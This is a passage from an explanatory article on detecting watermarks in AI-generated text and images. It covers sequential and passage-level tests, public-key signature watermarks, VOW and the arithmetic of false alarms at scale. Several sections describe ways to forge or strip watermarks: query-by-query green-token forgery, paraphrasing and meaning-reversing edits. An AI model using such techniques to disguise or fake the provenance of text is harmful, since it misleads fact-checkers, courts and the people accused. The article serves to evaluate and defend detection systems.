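When the marked tokens form one passage, a detector can do much better by testing only that passage. Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens contains one AI-written passage of 170 tokens with g = 0.5. By the length formula, a whole-document test would need more than 300,000 tokens at this share of marked tokens.

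Scanning every 200-token window instead means running 9,801 tests, which requires the same correction as trying many keys. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000, each window needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in a billion. Meeting that threshold takes about 168 marked tokens instead of 100, a small increase compared with the extra marked tokens needed when the passage is diluted in the whole document.

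Checking a text repeatedly while a model is still writing it also raises the risk of a false alarm, since an ordinary p-value covers only one check at a length fixed in advance. Su and colleagues solve this with an e-process, a running measure of the evidence for a watermark. It starts at 1, and each token multiplies it by a factor whose average is at most 1 when there is no watermark. Ville's inequality then guarantees that, in unwatermarked text, the probability of the measure ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so the operator can use 1/α as the detection threshold, check after every token and stop at any time.

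The ratio r^(2/3) + r^(3/2) can serve as the factor, since it averages 1 when r is uniform. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector flags the text once the product of the factors reaches a million. If every choice were between "cold" and "wet", this would take about 80 tokens on average. A factor based on the wrong probabilities makes the product grow more slowly but does not add false alarms. Su and colleagues therefore let the detector learn a suitable factor from the tokens it has already seen. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) offers a version that need not store the full history of scores.

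The guarantee still depends on each new r being uniform regardless of what came before. Ma warns that repeated contexts can break this assumption, so an e-process needs deduplication, as an ordinary test does. An e-process also shows only that the text so far contains the watermark, not where the watermark is.

### FissionGuard, step by step

A detector that finds a suspicious passage cannot simply test it on the same scores. Suppose it waits for a token with a p-value below 0.01 and then tests that token. The p-value will be below 0.01 every time, even in text without a watermark. Wei and colleagues designed FissionGuard to avoid this. It works as follows:

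1. Convert each token's p-value into a normal score and mix it with random noise in two different ways. This gives an alarm value and a validation value, which are independent of each other if the token is unmarked.
2. Scan the alarm values as tokens arrive. When they become unusually strong, fix the end of a candidate passage there and choose the start that gives the strongest evidence.
3. Turn to the validation values of that passage. The null hypothesis is that at most a share η of its tokens are marked, say 25%.
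4. Set aside as many of the strongest values as this hypothesis allows to be marked, and combine the rest into a p-value.
5. Report the passage if the p-value is below a level that depends on the results of earlier tests. Then start again at the next token.

Step 4 sets aside a few strongly marked tokens that could otherwise make a mostly human passage look suspicious. This lets the test check whether the passage contains more marked tokens than the limit.

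FissionGuard controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported passages that are false alarms. A reported passage counts as a false alarm if its marked share is η or less. The proof holds for texts of any finite length if the keyed numbers at unmarked positions are independent of the text and of one another. Wei and colleagues limit the FDR to 10%, which is a much weaker guarantee than a false-positive rate of one in a million. In a text with no watermark, every report is a false alarm, so the chance of at least one report can be as high as 10%.

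In tests on 4,096-token texts from two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, with η = 25%, the method recovered 93% to 98% of the marked tokens, and fewer than 1% of its reports were false. A detector that reported every passage its scan found had a false discovery rate of 18% to 37%. Searching with every other token and testing with the rest also controlled the errors, but recovered as little as 85% of the marked tokens.

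The models ran at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, which made their output far more random than usual and the watermark easier to find. Results also depend on how the marked tokens are arranged. In simulations with η = 50%, FissionGuard recovered 87% of marked tokens when they formed solid blocks, but only 0.3% when the same number were scattered among unmarked ones.

Searching a document for marked text can take a lot of computation when the watermark is slow to check. *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) divides a document into blocks, samples some tokens from each and uses the remaining checks on the most suspicious blocks. In one experiment, this method found 90% of the marked text after checking 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method had to check about 90% of the tokens. The new method controls the expected share of unmarked text within the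 blocks it reports, even if the evidence from different blocks is related. This guarantee requires valid evidence for each block, which is straightforward only when "unmarked" means that a block contains no marked tokens.

### Individual tokens and the marked share

Identifying every marked token is harder still. In Gumbel-max, a token with a model probability of 0.6 has an average r of 0.625 if it is marked and 0.5 if it is not, so a single value of r is not enough to tell which it is. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that in their model of edited text, no rule that judges each token by its own score can find nearly all marked tokens while keeping the share of false finds near zero. Even finding a few marked tokens reliably is harder than detecting that the text contains a watermark, because detection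 can combine weak evidence from many tokens.

The SPOT method looks for a threshold on r above which there are many more tokens than chance would produce. It estimates the share of those tokens that are unmarked and picks the lowest threshold at which that share is acceptable. Given an accurate estimate of the overall marked share, SPOT guarantees that the unmarked share above the threshold tends to zero as texts grow longer. It doesn't guarantee a firm limit on that share for a text of, say, 400 tokens.

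In experiments with 400-token texts and random word replacement, SPOT found 43% of the surviving marked tokens at a temperature of 1, 20% at 0.7 and 12% at 0.5. It wrongly selected up to 5% of unmarked tokens. Blanchet and colleagues tuned the method's settings for the best result, so an operator who has to choose them in advance may do worse.

A reader may care more about how much of a document a model wrote than about individual tokens. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, calculate a minimum share of watermarked tokens for any selection of tokens. All of these minimums are correct at once with 95% probability, so a reader can choose passages after seeing the evidence, and later change the selection, without invalidating the result.

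An unmarked token is equally likely to have an r above or below 0.5. The method gives more weight to tokens whose r is far from 0.5, especially when their neighbours' values are too, and then checks whether too many of the high-weight tokens lie above 0.5. The weights don't depend on which side of 0.5 a value is on, so they can't bias this check. In principle, the method tests every possible set of tokens for the absence of a mark. The minimum for a passage is the smallest number of marked tokens consistent with the test results, and a mathematical shortcut makes it fast to calculate.

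He and colleagues tried it on a 5,454-token report that combined excerpts about a real database failure with three analyses written by Qwen3.5-9B and lightly edited by the researchers. The method certified that at least 15.9% of the tokens were marked, when the true share was 36.8%. For three selected passages totaling 1,868 tokens, it certified at least 36.1%, when the true share was 97.5%. When the researchers assessed these passages separately and added up the results, the method certified only 14.6%.

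These minimums can support a claim that a model wrote at least a certain part of a document, but a low minimum is weak evidence of human authorship. About 96% of the tokens in the three analyses still carried the watermark, yet the highest minimum for any 128-token window in the report was 1.6%.

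## Who can run the detector, and what happens when it checks billions of items?

Nearly all the tests described so far need the watermark's key. Under private-key detection, the company that made the model keeps the key and either runs the test itself or answers other people's queries, so outsiders have to trust its answer. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations where this may be a problem. Someone who wonders whether an AI wrote the summary of their medical record may not want to send it to the company. And a company in court over a harmful text has a stake in what its own detector reports.

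Sharing the key would solve both problems, but anyone with the key can also forge the watermark. With a green-list key, a forger can look up the green words and fill a text with them. The detector will report a tiny p-value, which will be correct because so many green words would almost never appear by chance. But the p-value doesn't account for someone deliberately choosing words to match the key.

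Some forgeries don't need the key. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who change a few words of a genuine watermarked text to reverse its meaning, which leaves most of the watermark in place. An attacker who can query a detector can also keep generating unmarked drafts until the detector flags one by luck. This takes about 1,000 drafts on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and about a million at a rate of 1 in a million, so a strict threshold makes this crude kind of forgery much harder.

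### Public detection by digital signature

Fairoze and colleagues replace the statistical pattern with a digital signature. The company signs with a secret key and publishes a second key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The method hides the signature in the text as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
2. The company computes a hash of this passage (a short digital fingerprint) and signs it.
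3. It adds redundancy, so that the detector can repair a few errors, and scrambles the resulting bits to make them look random.
4. The model writes a block of 16 or 32 characters. If the block's own hash matches the next one or two bits, the block stays in the text. If not, the model tries again. With two bits per block, about one attempt in four succeeds.
5. The model repeats step 4 until the text contains all 328 bits, or 360 with error correction.

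Anyone with the public key can then extract the opening passage and the bits and check whether the signature is valid. The detector needs no score or threshold. It raises a false alarm only if an unmarked text contains a valid signature by chance, which is so unlikely that it should never happen in practice. An outsider would have to break the signature scheme to write such a text on purpose, so this guarantee also covers forgery. It doesn't stop anyone from pasting a long, genuine marked passage into a different document.

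In the experiments, the signature took up about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, while a green list may need only 100 to 170. The signature also has to survive almost intact. The proof guarantees detection only if the text keeps an unbroken run twice as long as the signature, since a shorter run might not contain a complete one.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues tested this method independently in *VOW* (2026). It detected 97.4% of unedited 1,000-token texts but failed when they swapped in synonyms or paraphrased the text. The two groups got different results on text quality. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade news-style passages and found no clear loss, while Luan and colleagues saw a small model's accuracy on school maths problems fall from 81% to 1%. The difference may come from entropy, which is roughly how much choice the model has in what to write next. The proof that the signature leaves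 quality unchanged assumes that every block has enough entropy, and a maths solution often has very little.

### VOW, step by step

Luan and colleagues' own method, VOW, keeps the green list and its secret key. It lets an organisation test a document without showing it to the company or trusting the company's answer:

1. Before using the watermark, the company signs and publishes a record that fixes a public key, the context window, the green share γ, the rule for repeats and the level α.
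2. The organisation lists every distinct combination of a context window and the token that follows it in the document.
3. It converts each combination x into a mathematical object H(x) and raises it to a random secret power r. To the company, the result H(x)^r looks random.
4. The company raises each result to the power k, its secret key, and sends back H(x)^(rk). It adds a proof that it used the key to which the published record commits it.
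5. The organisation checks the proof and removes r, which leaves H(x)^k. A final hash turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and the token is green if the number is below γ.
6. The organisation counts the green tokens and calculates the exact binomial p-value itself.

The company can refuse to answer, but the check in step 5 will catch any wrong answer. If the organisation saves the exchange, a court could later repeat the calculation without the key or the company's help, though it would have to see the document.

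VOW raised 6 false alarms on a million unmarked web texts, where 10 were expected at its stated rate of 1 in 100,000. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 14, so the result agrees with the stated rate but cannot confirm it precisely. At looser thresholds, which provide more data, VOW raised 747 false alarms where the stated rate allowed 1,000, and 8,113 where it allowed 10,000. An exact test tends to fall below its stated rate because green counts are whole numbers, so the threshold has to be the first count that is strict enough. SelfHash, an older green-list variant, raised 136 false alarms at the strictest level, nearly 14 times its stated rate.

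At that level, VOW detected 93.6% of watermarked texts with 100 tokens and 99.4% of those with 200. After an AI paraphrased the texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even with a false-positive rate of 1%.

VOW does not prevent forgery, because anyone who uses it learns the color of every token they ask about. Luan and colleagues had a small model write new text without the key. At each step they asked about the model's most likely token, then about the second most likely if the first was red, and used a green one if they found it. With half of all tokens green, this makes about three-quarters of the text green. A text with 300 distinct combinations needs about 188 green ones to be flagged, and these texts had about 225. The detector flagged all 1,000 forgeries as watermarked, and each forgery took about 1.5 queries per token. A company that could read the queries might notice this pattern,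 but VOW hides them to protect honest users.

### Publishing half of the key

The more a public detector reveals, the more it helps an attacker. Milis and colleagues published the key of a Gumbel-max watermark and tried to forge the mark on human-written answers by changing 10% of the words. With the detection threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they succeeded for 0.2% of texts without a detector, 0.3% with one that returned only yes or no, and 56.3% with one that returned a score for every token. Publishing the p-value is nearly as risky as publishing token scores, because an attacker can change one word and see how the p-value changes.

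The case for keeping the detector secret is weaker for watermark removal. Rephrasing texts with another model removed the mark from 70.4% of them without access to a detector. Access to a yes-or-no detector raised this to 81.4%.

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys, with the model choosing one at random for each token. The company publishes one key and keeps the other private. An attacker who uses the public detector to forge a watermark raises the public score more than the private one. In untampered text, the two keys are equally likely to give a token the higher score. The company can therefore repeatedly swap the two scores at random positions and see how often the total gap is at least as large as the one observed. If this rarely happens, the observed gap is a sign of tampering.

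The strongest forgery attack made almost all the human texts pass the watermark test, but the tampering test caught most of them. Only the company can run the tampering test, so a member of the public would still see a positive result for a forged text and would have to ask the company whether to believe it.

### Who can check what in late 2026

Public access to text detectors is still limited. Anthropic offers its Claude detector as a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it. A university may qualify, but the list does not include individual students who want to check an accusation of AI use. Anthropic's guide to the detector gives no false-positive or detection rate. In the guide, Anthropic warns that text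 from several older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes settings such as temperature.

Anthropic has signed the EU's June 2026 Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. The Code requires watermarks in free-form text above 200 tokens but lets signatories restrict text detection to verified experts. In VOW's experiments, 200 tokens were enough for a strict and sensitive test, provided nobody had rewritten the text.

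On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website, SynthID.com, where anyone can upload an image or video. According to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), the site can detect only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

### The arithmetic of scale

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many errors when a detector checks billions of items. At a rate of one in a million, it would falsely flag about 1,000 of every billion unmarked items.

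Anthropic describes its watermark as a way of determining the likelihood that Claude was involved in a text. For a flagged text, that likelihood is the share of flags that are correct. If a share π of all items carry the mark, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is α, it equals

πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

Suppose 1% of items are marked and the detector catches 80% of them. Among a million items, it correctly flags 8,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,900 unmarked items, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it wrongly flags only about 10. The table gives the share of correct flags for other cases at the same detection rate.

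| False-positive rate | 10% of items marked | 1% marked | 1 in 10,000 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 89% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

Even when 99.9% of flags are correct, false alarms can still affect many people. With a billion items, 1% of them watermarked, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 9,900 false alarms. That hardly matters to a developer filtering AI text out of training data, but it would matter a great deal if each flag led to a suspended account.

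Running many companies' detectors on the same item raises the chance of a false positive, just as trying many keys does. If 100 independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1%, 63% of unmarked texts will trigger at least one of them. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

### Setting a threshold for billions of images

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image*, Google's account of its image watermark, that the company had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. They expect detectors to run far more often than the software that adds the mark, because social networks and search engines may eventually check most of what people share.

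Gowal and colleagues reject the usual formulas for image detectors, which treat each decoded bit as a fair coin toss. They recommend conformal p-values, which compare a new image with a large set of images known to be unmarked. If k of n such images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is

(k + 1) / (n + 1).

Comparing a new image with a set of unmarked images requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the new image has to resemble those in the set. With n images in the set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires at least 999,999 unmarked images. An operator can add new kinds of images to the set without retraining the detector.

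The detector can also calculate a second p-value by comparing the image with a set of marked ones. It can then withhold a verdict when the score fits both sets or neither. Gowal and colleagues say that abstaining this way can control false alarms and missed watermarks at the same time, although it leaves some images undecided.

They also insist on one threshold for all images. Whoever runs a detector doesn't know whether someone has cropped, compressed or rotated an image, so studies that choose a separate threshold for each kind of change make detectors look better than they are. Each new version of the watermark also gives the detector one more pattern to look for, because Google cannot recall images it has already marked.

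The paper gives no threshold for Google's own service, but it reports tests of SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. Under the harshest alterations, SynthID-O detected 99.7% of marked images at an average false-positive rate of 0.1%. That false-positive rate would mean a million false alarms for every billion unmarked images. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 photographs are also far too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

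### Reported errors

Some of the errors users have reported came from the chatbot that passed on the result. Before Google opened its website, it told the public to check images by asking Gemini. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Maarten Schenk describes uploading a real file and an AI-generated one to the same chat, one after the other. He tried photos and videos in both orders, and each time Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. Even a watermark test that made no errors would have looked unreliable through this interface. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault.

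An earlier case is harder to explain. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, altered to show her crying. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* reports that Gemini gave three conflicting answers about this image. The first was that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. The second didn't mention SynthID and called the picture authentic, describing Armstrong as "stoic". The third was that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

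The second answer was clearly the chatbot's mistake. The contradiction between the first and third could mean a false alarm, a missed watermark or another fault in Gemini. Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy.

The altered arrest photograph also shows why "AI-generated" and "real" are poor labels for a detector's results. If someone edits a real photograph with a tool that adds a watermark, finding the mark is a correct detection, even if most of the scene is genuine. An entirely AI-generated picture can also be mistaken for an edited photograph. Novak tested one showing Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace, and Gemini replied that Grimace had been added to a real photograph.

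The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that the SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The update suggests a problem with the tool, but a denial alone does not rule out an AI edit, since the person who posts a photograph may not know how someone else edited it.

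Estimating a detector's error rate from five false alarms requires knowing how many unmarked images it checked. A detector with an error rate of one in a million would produce five false alarms after checking about five million unmarked images. If the five came from a few thousand politicians' photographs, the rate would be closer to one in a thousand.
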